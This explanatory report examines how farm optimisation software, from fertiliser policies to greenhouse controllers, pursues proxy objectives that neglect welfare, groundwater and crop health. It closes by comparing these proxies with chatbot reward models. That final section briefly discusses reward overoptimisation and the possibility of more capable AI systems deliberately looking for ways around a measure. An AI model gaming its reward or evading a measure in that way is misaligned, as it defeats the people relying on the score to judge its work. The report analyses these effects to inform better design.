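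None of these researchers reports a policy that raised its score by exploiting an error in a simulator. Applying fertiliser late exploited the definition of efficiency, which would be just as exploitable on a real farm. The policy with free nitrogen came closer to exploiting a simulator error, because the simulated maize yielded normally under a dose that would probably kill real plants, but the policy gained almost nothing from such a high dose. Wu and colleagues' policy had an unrealistic advantage because the test was designed with repeated weather. Researchers would probably miss a subtler error, since they usually score a policy in the simulator they trained it in.

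Field trials would help find such errors. WUR's *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years* (2025) announced that CropGym would choose fertiliser dates and amounts for winter wheat in Lithuania from April 2025, as part of an EU project called Smart Droplets. Results from an earlier test in Spain were not yet available. The project also planned for a converted tractor to carry out the recommendations by itself, according to Food Ingredients First's *CropGym*. In May 2026, the project's results page, CORDIS's *Accelerating the achievement of EU Green Deal Goals*, listed no field-trial results.

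A trial that measures only grain and fertiliser could show whether a policy is profitable, but not whether it protects water from nitrogen leaching. Simulator software can calculate leaching and subtract it from the reward every day, but on a farm someone has to collect water from below the roots or rely on a proxy such as the nitrogen surplus.

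## Irrigation and greenhouse control

Preventing drainage from fields reduces nitrate leaching, but in many places the same drainage refills the aquifer that farmers pump from. An irrigation system that loses less water to drainage can therefore leave less groundwater for other people.

### How an irrigation scheduler decides

An irrigation scheduler keeps a running account of how much water the soil has lost since it was last full. In its simplest form:

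today's deficit = yesterday's deficit + water used by the crop − rain − irrigation that reached the roots

The software estimates the crop's water use from the weather, or measures soil moisture with probes. When the deficit passes a threshold, the crop is due for irrigation. The amount to apply is the deficit divided by the system's efficiency, which is the share of applied water that the crop uses. To make up a deficit of 30 mm, a system with 60% efficiency has to apply 50 mm, and one with 90% efficiency 33 mm.

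A scheduler like this is designed to give the crop enough water without applying more than it needs. Its calculation doesn't include the aquifer's level. Some schedulers also weigh extra yield against the cost of pumping, but that cost can be a poor measure of how scarce water is. Hendricks and Peterson, who studied over 14,000 fields in Kansas across 16 years, explain that farmers there pay for the energy to pump groundwater but not for the water itself. In simulations by Tao and colleagues, a maize irrigation policy used far more water when water was free.

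### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Withdrawal is the water a farm takes from a river or aquifer. Consumption is the part that evaporates or passes through the crop into the air, so nobody nearby can use it again. The rest soaks into the ground or runs off, and other people may use it later.

Suppose a farm withdraws 100 units of water and irrigates at 60% efficiency, and all the water the crop doesn't use drains back to the aquifer. The farmer then buys equipment that is 90% efficient.

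| | Withdrawn | Consumed | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| New equipment, crop uses the same amount | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| New equipment, crop uses more | 80 | 72 | 8 |

In the last row, withdrawal falls by a fifth and consumption rises by a fifth. The farm's water meter shows a saving, but the aquifer loses 72 units a year instead of 60. Even if the crop used the same amount of water as before, the aquifer would gain nothing, because the farm would pump 33 fewer units and 33 fewer would drain back.

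The new equipment also gives the farmer a reason to irrigate more. The farmer used to pump 1.67 units of water for each unit that reached the crop and now pumps 1.11, so the pumping cost of each useful unit falls by a third. At the lower cost, it may be profitable to give the same crop more water, switch to a crop that needs more or irrigate more land.

If the lost water had evaporated instead of draining back, the farm would have consumed all 100 units with the old equipment and 80 with the new, which is a real saving. An efficiency figure alone doesn't show whether lost water evaporates or drains back.

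### Subsidised sprinklers in Kansas

Irrigation accounts for 70% of the water people extract worldwide, according to *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018). Governments subsidise efficient equipment partly in the hope of freeing water for cities and the environment. Grafton and colleagues conclude that the equipment rarely does this, and that decision-makers have typically not known or understood the importance of accounting for water across a whole river basin. The Australian Water Association's *Research shows irrigation efficiency projects actually lead to more water use* summarises their finding that farms' water consumption, groundwater extraction and consumption per hectare can all rise.

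Kansas tried such subsidies on a large scale. Many farmers in western Kansas irrigate with centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that rotate around the middle of a field. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, public programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of new equipment, mainly "dropped nozzles" that lose less water to evaporation and wind, according to California WaterBlog's *Paradox on the plains* (2013). The aim was to slow the depletion of the High Plains Aquifer.

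Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, compared water use with the two kinds of nozzle and found that farmers did not apply less water to a given crop after converting, and that groundwater extraction rose. Because farmers chose whether to convert, such a study has to separate the effect of the nozzles from that of any existing plans to irrigate more. But the finding fits the economics, since the nozzles made useful water cheaper and nothing else in the programme discouraged pumping. Chicago Policy Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Subsidized Irrigation Conservation* likewise predicts that farmers will use their savings for higher yields or thirstier crops.

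Dropped nozzles should save some water because they reduce evaporation as well as drainage, but the saving is small. Upendram and Peterson (2007), in *Groundwater Conservation and the Impact of an Irrigation Technology Upgrade*, simulated maize and sorghum in Kansas and found that, with a low-capacity well, the upgrade cut consumption by less than an inch (25 mm), all of it from reduced droplet evaporation. More precise equipment also lets farmers keep using wells that have become too weak for older sprinklers, so the aquifer can keep falling.

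The state had some warning from *Evaluation of Water Conservation from More Efficient Irrigation Systems*, a report by Golden and Peterson (2006) for the Kansas Water Office. They wrote that the new technology had clearly benefited farmers but that its effect on the aquifer was less clear. They also noted that state agencies had to reduce groundwater consumption in absolute terms. The subsidies instead rewarded installing efficient equipment.

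Farmers and officials therefore made different mistakes, if the farmers made one at all. A farmer who maximised profit ignored the aquifer because nobody charged for its water. The officials did care about the aquifer, but they measured water savings badly by using efficiency as a proxy, which was enough to make the programme fail without anyone gaming it.

### Capping the total

Grafton and colleagues argue that governments should combine efficiency with proper water accounts and a cap on extraction. They also call for assessing uncertainties, valuing trade-offs and better understanding irrigators' incentives. In Policy Forum's *Five steps avoid global water tragedy*, they criticise a United Nations panel of heads of state for recommending in May 2018 incentives for efficient water use without recognising that these could increase consumption.

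Unlike a subsidy, a cap limits what a farmer can do with the water saved, but its effect depends on whether it applies to pumping or consumption. In the example above, a limit of 80 units on pumping would hold consumption to 48 units with the old equipment and 72 with the new. The farm could therefore obey the cap, upgrade its sprinklers and consume more of the aquifer's water than it did before either change. To keep consumption at the original 60 units, the regulator would have to lower the pumping limit to 67 as efficiency rose, or limit consumption directly.

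A limit on consumption is harder to enforce because a meter on the well records pumping, but someone has to estimate consumption from the weather, the crop or satellite images. Chicago Policy Review notes that a right to apply a certain amount of water differs legally from a right to deplete the aquifer by that amount. It also describes extraction quotas and water taxes as unpopular, which helps explain why governments try subsidies first.

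Taxpayers share the cost of a subsidy, while a cap can reduce the harvests of the farmers under it. Without a cap, the harm falls on others. In *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, Grafton, Perry and Williams warn that lower stream flows and less water seeping into aquifers can be very expensive for other water users and threaten riverside habitats.

### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

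Greenhouse growers can avoid much of this problem by collecting and reusing drained water. However, they spend far more on energy, and their energy use depends largely on the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide levels they choose.

The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which Wageningen University has organised since 2018, tests software that controls greenhouses. Each of the five teams remotely controls a real 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment. Its algorithms set the heating, vents, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and usually irrigation, while greenhouse staff do the manual work. The organisers run a sixth compartment for comparison.

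| Edition | Crop | Best team's net profit | Comparison | Teams that beat the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 (growers) | 1 of 5 |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 (growers) | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | €5.93 per m² | €4.64 (reference compartment) | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 (organisers' own algorithm) | 2 of 5 |

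The profits cannot be compared between rows because the organisers changed the prices and the costs they counted. Each strategy also had only one compartment, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. The 2020 tomato result is the strongest evidence that software can help, since all five teams beat the growers. The published profits for that year are about €3–4 lower than income minus the listed costs, but the growers come last by either measure.

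*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that every team still had people involved in its decisions, so the result doesn't show that software can replace growers. The experiment compared growers with teams of people who had both horticultural knowledge and software. The teams also knew all the prices in advance, which no commercial grower does.

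### Lamps and the price of energy

Net profit made up half of the score in 2018. Energy, carbon dioxide, water and pesticide use per kilogram of cucumbers made up another 20%, and a jury awarded the remaining 30% for the algorithm, according to Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*.

The winning team, Sonoma, used its lamps heavily. It spent €10.97 per square metre on electricity, against the growers' €8.89, and harvested 6% more top-grade cucumbers. The growers lost the fewest young fruits and got the most cucumber from each unit of light for almost the whole season, both signs of skilled growing. But electricity was cheap, and as a rule of thumb 1% more light gives 1% more yield, so Sonoma's extra light was worth the cost.

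| Energy per kg of crop | Sonoma, 2018 | Growers, 2018 | Winner, 2020 | Growers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (kWh) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |

HortiDaily's *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that in 2020 profit again counted for half of the score and resource use for 20%. The winner, AuTomatoes, cut heating far more than the growers did, by allowing higher humidity and opening the vents less. It also had the highest yield of the six compartments, at 14.4 kg per square metre, while the lowest was 12.9 kg. The growers also harvested a lot, but they doubled the number of stems near the end, which raised their labour costs. In this case the most profitable strategy also used less energy.

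Increasing profit doesn't always save energy. After the experiment, Hemming and colleagues used a simulation to find the most profitable number of lamp hours in each week. The simulated gain was largest, at €3.60 per square metre, for the team that had used the least artificial light. Electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 4 cents at night.

If the power stations emitted 0.3 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, for example, generating the electricity for each kilogram of the winner's tomatoes would emit 5.6 kg of CO₂. A charge of €100 per tonne of CO₂ would add 3 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour and make some of the extra light unprofitable. Without such a charge, a profit-maximising program treats clean and dirty electricity alike if they cost the same.

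By 2024 the organisers had raised the electricity price to 30 cents at peak times and 20 cents at others. The 2022 winner used no lamps, but it was growing lettuce in early summer. The best lighting strategy therefore depends heavily on the crop, the season and the energy price, so software tuned for one set of prices may waste energy or lose money under another.

### Crowded lettuce

The 2022 edition required much more autonomy. Teams practised on one crop and competed on a second (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk et al., 2023, *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*). Each manual intervention cost a team €1 per square metre.

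A lettuce was worth 50 cents if it weighed at least 250 g, 40 cents if it weighed between 220 and 250 g, and nothing if it was lighter or visibly deformed. Income also depended on the average number of heads per square metre over the growing period. An algorithm could therefore earn more by keeping the plants close together for longer, provided they still reached the required weight without visible deformities.

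The scoring partly captured the harm done by crowding. DigitalCucumbers kept its young plants so close together that their roots tangled, which the researchers link to burnt leaf edges and stretched, malformed plants. MondayLettuce had the highest average density and lost €0.47 per square metre. But the team with the lowest density also had many damaged plants, so crowding wasn't the only cause of damage. Koala, the winner, combined a moderate density with good quality and low costs.

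The charge for interventions changed the result too. DigitalCucumbers would have made €6.39 per square metre, well above the reference, but the charges for its three interventions cut this to €3.39. The charge made sense for the contest because the organisers wanted to encourage autonomy, but a commercial grower would have no reason to treat a useful correction as a loss.

All five teams harvested late, between five and nine days after their lettuces reached 250 g. Extra weight earned them nothing, and waiting used more energy and space. The weight was hard to judge partly because the cameras were above the crop, and in the last weeks the heads became denser without looking much bigger.

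### Dwarf tomatoes and the value of a pot plant

Dwarf tomatoes are small potted plants that shops sell whole. Wageningen University & Research's *Greenhouse competition* explains that each plant should have both ripe and almost-ripe fruit, so customers can watch the last tomatoes turn red at home.

Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, say that a dwarf tomato plant's real value is ornamental. They had no clear way to measure ornamental value from camera images or crop weight, so they based the price on the weight and dry matter content of the ripe fruit. A plant was unsellable if less than a third of its fruit was ripe, but there was no upper limit on the ripe share. The score was profit per square metre per day.

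From mid-September until harvest, the teams could not access their algorithms except for a few approved interventions. Team IDEAS won with an average of 39.7 pots per square metre, compared with 25.3 in the organisers' compartment. Its plants each had less ripe fruit than the others' (219 g against 252–283 g), but the price stopped rising at 150 g. Under this scoring, teams had much more to gain from growing extra plants than from growing bigger ones.

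IDEAS's plants grew into one another as they competed for light, and staff had trouble separating them. In several compartments, lower leaves turned yellow and thin stems made the plants unstable. Maree and colleagues note that these problems had little effect on the result because the objective didn't include them, but that a commercial grower might have to consider them.

At harvest, at least 76% of the fruit was ripe in every compartment, and nearly all of it was ripe in two of them. Customers who bought those two crops would have seen almost no fruit ripen. Harvesting this late was partly a mistake even by the contest's own standard. Maree and colleagues calculate that harvesting 5–11 days earlier would have raised profits by 17% for IDEAS and 50% for the second-placed team. Harvesting too early carried a heavier penalty than harvesting too late, and the cameras couldn't see the lower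 fruit well.

The strategy looks much better if the goal is to sell tomatoes instead of plants. Maree and colleagues estimate that IDEAS's method would yield 45 kg per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in well-equipped greenhouses with lamps. The estimate assumes that a new crop starts as soon as the last one ends, but the density did produce more fruit. IDEAS found a good way to increase fruit weight, which was a bad measure only of a plant's ornamental value.

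### Pests, faults and commercial systems

The 2024 profit formula had no term for crop health. Maree and colleagues say that healthy crops cope better with extreme weather, pests and equipment failures, but that it is still unclear how to include this in an algorithm's objective. An algorithm that learns from a few good seasons could undervalue a plant's reserves, because they matter little when nothing goes wrong.

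The organisers gave bonus points, separate from the profit formula, for good decisions about biological pest control. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) says that bonuses and penalties only changed the order between second and fourth place. One team, whose algorithm had no pest data, brought its harvest forward by about ten days for fear of whiteflies, although the organisers' experts didn't consider them a serious risk.

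Another algorithm decided when to water by weighing some of the pots. When staff spaced the plants out, the number of pots on the scale changed and the algorithm stopped irrigating completely, so the team had to intervene. Otherwise, the crop would have died before the loss showed up in profit.

Hemming said in January 2025 that no grower had yet fully automated a crop from start to finish, although some used autonomous temperature control. Wageningen University & Research announced a fifth edition of its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge for 2026.

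Commercial systems are spreading. Holmes (2026) reports in *Can computers grow better crops?* that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use software from Hexafarms, a Berlin company that raised €4.8 million to expand in Europe. Its system uses sensors and machine learning to monitor and adjust growing conditions, and the company is adding robots and automatic pest detection. The founder, David Ahmed, says the system can bring growers significant extra revenue, which is plausible given the 2020 tomato results. But revenue doesn't account for costs such as energy, so growers would also need to see profit, energy use and crop quality.

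## Ways to put welfare and ecology into the objective

The organisers of the 2024 greenhouse contest knew their profit formula ignored crop health, but they weren't sure how to include it. Anyone who wants farm software to protect lame cows or a village well has the same problem. They can add a weighted term to the objective, set a hard limit, charge for the damage, count results differently, or check the results with a measure that nobody optimises.

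### Why omitted values decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that counts only some of them. They assume that:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once these run out, more of one means less of another.
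- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The objective rises with every attribute it counts, and nobody changes it.
- The machine continues until it cannot improve its score any further.

If the program settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose a barn program's objective includes output but not welfare. While welfare is above its minimum, the program can score higher by lowering welfare slightly and using the freed resources to raise output, so it has not yet reached a final state.

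In a hypothetical barn, output *x* and welfare *y* draw on the same limited space, labour and feed, so *x*² + *y*² cannot exceed 100. The owner values both equally.

| Output | Highest possible welfare | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising output from 5 to 7 makes the owner better off, but the last unit of output reduces welfare by 4.4 units.

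The loss in this barn is limited because welfare cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this second condition. The result holds whichever attributes the designer counts, as long as at least one is missing.

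### How far the result applies to farms

On farms, output and welfare often rise and fall together, which the model does not account for. A pig too ill to eat doesn't gain weight, so a program that maximises growth would not do better by making pigs that ill. This limits how far welfare falls, but animals have usually begun to suffer long before that limit is reached.

The result applies best where the harm doesn't reduce the measured output. For example, the parents of broiler chickens can go hungry and still produce chicks, and nitrate that leaves a field pollutes other people's water.

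Cost can also stop the decline. When nitrogen was free, the simulated maize policy applied about a hundred times as much as it did at a normal price. The price of fertiliser protected the groundwater, although nobody had set it for that purpose. Laws are designed to give this kind of protection, but they cover only the things they name. Norway's lice limit, for example, keeps lice numbers down but doesn't cover the injuries caused by delousing.

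Many farms are also far from the end point the theorem describes. Even the maize policy trained only on profit caused far less leaching than standard advice, because it cut waste. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which values are at risk than for predicting how much harm a particular farm will do.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every attribute the objective omits at its starting level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. The French feed researchers did nearly this when they allowed none of six environmental impacts to rise by more than 5%. But this remedy requires a complete list of what to protect, and someone with that list could have written a better objective.

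The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, each time counting the attributes that matter most at the time. In the hypothetical barn at an output of 9, giving up a little output gains about twice as much welfare, so the next version should count welfare. Regular revision guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Danish pig breeders have revised their litter target in much this way. But corrections to breeding reach commercial farms slowly, so even slow optimisation can do a lot of damage before they arrive.

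### Weighted terms and hard limits

A weighted term changes the objective from output alone to output minus a weight times the harm. The designer must be able to measure the harm and must decide how much output to give up to avoid one unit of it. If the weight is too small, the term has little effect, as with survival in LP5 and leaching in the early maize reward.

Weighted sums can also miss every compromise. Suppose a broiler company can run its houses in three ways:

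| House | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 10 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 6 | 5 |
| Spacious | 4 | 10 |

With a weight *w* on welfare, the intermediate house scores higher than the crowded one only if *w* is above 1.33, and higher than the spacious one only if *w* is below 0.4. No weight therefore makes the program choose the intermediate house. As the company raises the weight, the program switches from the crowded house to the spacious one at 0.75. If the company instead requires welfare to be at least 5, only the intermediate and spacious houses qualify, and the program picks the intermediate one because it has the higher output.

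To set a hard limit, the designer needs a defensible threshold and a reliable measurement but doesn't have to say what a unit of harm is worth. The usual failure is that the program goes right up to the limit, as the barn software did with ammonia. A limit that restricts each step but not the total change can also drift, as in the broiler temperature software. If no solution can satisfy all the limits, someone has to decide which one to relax.

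### Charging for the damage

A charge makes the harm a cost in the farm's accounts. It affects the owner, the manager and any program that minimises cost, and nobody has to rewrite the software. The regulator must know the damage per unit and measure how many units each farm causes.

A limit lets the regulator control the amount of harm but not the cost of complying, while a charge lets it control only the cost per unit of harm. In the three-ingredient pig feed, a nitrogen charge set 10 cents too low might not reduce nitrogen at all.

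Regulators often can't measure the damage itself. A government can record fertiliser sales much more easily than nitrate under a field, but a charge on fertiliser is the same for a kilogram the crop takes up as for one that leaches. Pain is even harder to charge for, and Net Merit's figure for mastitis, for example, leaves it out.

### Changing the unit or the time period

An objective can measure the right thing in the wrong unit. A cheap pig feed with a low climate impact per tonne of feed raised the impact per tonne of pig, because the pigs ate more of it. Counting antibiotics in weighted doses instead of milligrams removed the reward for switching to stronger drugs. Scoring hens by family included the harm they did to cage mates. The designer has to know where the harm ends up to choose a better unit.

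Changing the unit of measurement can create new loopholes. Danish pig farms stopped using colistin after its weighting in the measure of antibiotic use rose, but they used more neomycin. The unit also matters for water limits, since a cap on pumping can allow consumption to rise.

Measuring results over a longer period captures delayed harm, such as piglet deaths after the fifth day or the gradual loss of soil nitrogen. It also slows feedback, and over several seasons the effect of a decision becomes harder to separate from that of the weather. Discounting can undo much of the benefit. At 5% a year, losing €100 of soil fertility thirty years from now counts as a loss of only €23 today, so a program with a thirty-year horizon might still exhaust the soil.

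### Auditing with a measure nobody optimises

Machine learning developers use a version of this method to check for overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. They test the model on data they kept out of training. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

An inspector could examine a random sample of cows' feet to check a lameness camera, or collect water below the roots to check a fertiliser policy. These audits must use a measure that is closer to the real concern than the everyday measure, and that staff or software can't easily influence. The measure can be too expensive for daily use, because audits need only a sample.

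Audits can fail because farms know when the audits are coming, as with the lice counts in British Columbia. An audit can also have the same errors as the system it checks. For example, Norway approved lice cameras by comparing them with manual counts that were probably too low.

When an audit has serious consequences, people may start optimizing to pass it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats some distortion as unavoidable whenever people use metrics. Random checks still make cheating more expensive. If undercounting lice saves a farm €20,000 and inspectors recount one report in twenty, the fine has to exceed €400,000 before cheating stops paying on average. If they recount one in five, it only has to exceed €100,000. Both figures assume that a recount always exposes the cheating, but a recount based on 20 fish per pen will sometimes miss it.

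Tests before release can also become outdated if the system changes the conditions it was tested under. For example, wheat middlings could stop counting as a low-impact ingredient once many mills buy them.

### Paying people for what can be measured

Farms that use management software often also employ people who earn bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when only some results are measurable. They assume that the worker will do some work without a bonus, and that attention to one task leaves less for the others.

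Suppose a barn worker will happily work eight hours a day, split between raising growth and looking for sick pigs. The employer can weigh the pigs but can't tell how carefully the worker looked for sick ones. Let the day's value be the hours on growth multiplied by the hours on health, so neglecting either makes the day worthless. On a fixed wage, the worker follows instructions and spends four hours on each, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. With a growth bonus, the worker might work ten hours but spend them all on growth, for a value of 10 × 0 = 0.

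Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. When the tasks compete less directly, the best bonus rate for the measurable task is:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks is worth to the employer.
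- *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how quickly extra effort on each task becomes harder for the worker.
- *C*₁₂ shows how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder.
- *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the random error in the measurement.

If growth and health checks are each worth 10 (*B*₁ = *B*₂ = 10), with *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 2, *C*₁₂ = 1 and no measurement error, the best bonus rate is 10 − 5 = 5, half of what growth is worth. If health checks are worth 20 instead, the best rate is zero. If they are worth 10 but one walk through the barn serves both tasks, so that *C*₁₂ = −1, the best rate is 15. Whether a growth bonus harms the pigs therefore depends on how the work is organised as well as on the bonus.

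The employer can also split the tasks into separate jobs. One worker could earn a bonus for growth while another, on a fixed wage, looks after sick animals. Ownership also affects incentives, since a farmer who owns the land loses money if the soil deteriorates, whereas a contractor paid by the tonne does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus.

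The fixed wage works because people do useful things without a bonus, but a program will never look for sick pigs unless somebody builds that in. The closest equivalent for software is to keep it from making decisions that strongly affect unmeasured values. For example, a farm could let a program mix the feed and leave stocking density to a person whose pay doesn't depend on output.

### Which variants of Goodhart's law fit

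Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four variants, and the table matches farm cases and remedies to their definitions.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Farm case | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | Cows with exceptional milk records | Statistical correction |
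| Extremal | Optimisation reaches conditions where the old pattern fails | Litters with more piglets than the sow has teats | Limits that keep the system within familiar conditions |
| Causal | An action changes the measure without improving the goal | Fertiliser spread just before harvest | A measure closer to the goal |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims responds to the measure | Possible undercounting of lice | Independent audits |

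Regressional effects occur with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to correct, because statistics can allow for luck. Breeding software already does this by attributing only part of a cow's extra milk to her genes. The correction works for chance variation, but not when an owner pampers a prize cow.

The effect of selecting on a proxy also depends on the kind of error it contains. With normally distributed errors, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak effect, in which the proxy becomes less informative at the top. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, choosing the highest scores can do harm. Imagine a register of 10,000 cows in which ten milk yields have an extra zero. A breeder who picks the top 1,000 gets 990 excellent cows, but one who picks the top ten gets only the cows whose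 yields were mistyped.

Extremal effects can come from a model that is too simple or from a real change in conditions. The ripples in the broiler house's neural networks were a model error. Litters outgrowing the number of teats is a change in conditions, and total born was a better guide to how many piglets a sow could raise when litters were small. *Embedded Agency* points out that such changes are hard to foresee because they can be sudden.

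The adversarial variant includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The hypothetical manager who sold dying pigs to a dealer fits this pattern. The Norwegian lice counts fit it only if some of the undercounting was deliberate.

The fertiliser program that ignored the village well is a case of simple omission, which doesn't fit any of the variants neatly. The obvious remedy is to include the water in the objective. The pollution could also be described as an extremal effect, with profit as a proxy for everything people want, but that description makes the remedy harder to see.

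### Whether welfare may be traded for output

All these methods require someone to decide first how much welfare matters, and people disagree about whether welfare belongs in the same calculation as feed costs.

Welfare economists, who study how to weigh gains and losses across a society, would usually include animal welfare in the objective. They might estimate its value from what shoppers pay for eggs from uncaged hens. Every farm already trades welfare against cost, and an explicit weight at least lets outsiders see and dispute that trade. But what shoppers will pay depends on how much they know and care about the hens, which can differ greatly from how much the hens suffer. If shoppers don't know that the parents of broiler chickens go hungry, an estimate based on their purchases will leave out that hunger.

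Supporters of fixed limits hold that some treatment is unacceptable however much it saves. The Danish government's planned ban on extreme breeding is one such limit, and Baxter and colleagues propose that livestock technology should follow the medical principle of "first do no harm". Setting a limit still involves weighing costs, since an ammonia limit of 8 parts per million would protect pigs better than one of 20 but cost more. Once the limit is in force, however, a rise in the price of pork no longer justifies exceeding it.

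Singer and Tse question whether companies should make intensive farms more efficient at all. They point out that some AI companies advertise that they can keep more animals in the same space, and that cheaper animal products raise demand. Singer doesn't object to weighing harms against benefits, but he and Tse argue that the harms of factory farming would outweigh its benefits if people counted animals' suffering properly.

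Higher demand can reverse the apparent benefit of a welfare improvement. Suppose software reduces the suffering of each chicken by 10% but makes chicken cheaper, so that farms raise 15% more birds. Total suffering rises by 3.5%. If farms raise only 5% more birds, it falls by 5.5%. Nobody has shown which outcome is more typical, and software that makes farming more expensive could reduce the number of animals. A better objective may still be worth having for someone who regards intensive farming as wrong in itself, but it doesn't make the farm acceptable to them.

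### Who writes the objective

Breeding organisations, feed nutritionists, equipment makers and, increasingly, retailers write most farm objectives. Farmers can often change settings but rarely the underlying formula. Baxter and colleagues say that developers drive new technology more than user demand does, and want farmers, vets and animal welfare scientists to help design it.

Each group notices different things. One stock worker in a camera trial told the researchers, "I'm paid to watch the animals, not this". Norwegian sheep farmers said that technology gave them more control and improved their relationship with their sheep, but Baxter and colleagues found that the farmers said little about the animals' side of it. Sensors can also cause harm that isn't included in any formula. In one trial, a device too large and heavy for a pig affected the pig wearing it and the behaviour of its pen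 mates.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most farm software is unlikely to qualify, because food production isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although safety systems in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are. A simple program that opens a valve at a fixed threshold may not count as AI.

A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, ties safety components to the health and safety of "persons or property". Under it, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not have a safety function. A large share of the programs that mix feed, set growth curves and schedule milking fit that description.

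A component can still qualify if its failure endangers people or property. Livestock is generally property in law, so a ventilation fault that suffocated 40,000 chickens might count. The definition does not cover the ordinary side effects of a proxy objective, such as birds left panting by a controller that worked as designed, because nothing has failed.

The amendment also moved machinery, including milking robots, out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

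Some lighter duties already apply to farms. In 2025 the Act required organisations using AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, but the European Commission describes the safety chapter of its code of practice as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that builds a fertiliser adviser on someone else's model would not normally be one of those providers.

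Animal welfare and pollution laws do more to constrain farm objectives, because they apply whoever or whatever makes the decision. A pregnant sow in the EU must get bulky or high-fibre food whether a nutritionist or a program writes the recipe. But a company can sell farms a new system without first testing its effect on animals, whereas makers of medical devices must test their products before sale. Baxter and colleagues recommend comparable quality checks for livestock technology, especially wearable sensors. Coghlan and Parker set out a framework of the ways AI can harm animals, partly as a basis for regulation.

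### The comparison with trained AI models

Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. As in breeding, selecting for a score also changes traits correlated with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Training on that score lengthens answers without improving them, much as rich feed adds weight to pigs but doesn't improve their health.

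The comparison is weaker for systems that can look for ways around a measure. A feed program searches only the recipes that its ingredient list allows, and it cannot influence the laboratory's results. On farms, people do nearly all the deliberate gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably do not capture deliberate manipulation, because the models it studied were not capable enough, and it warns against extending its results to stronger ones. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so those experiments are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

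A feed program's objective is a readable formula, and the program optimises exactly that, so a developer can change what it optimises just by rewriting the formula. A neural network trained on a reward may not optimise for the same thing in new situations, so a developer who corrects the reward has to retrain the network and then find out what it learned.
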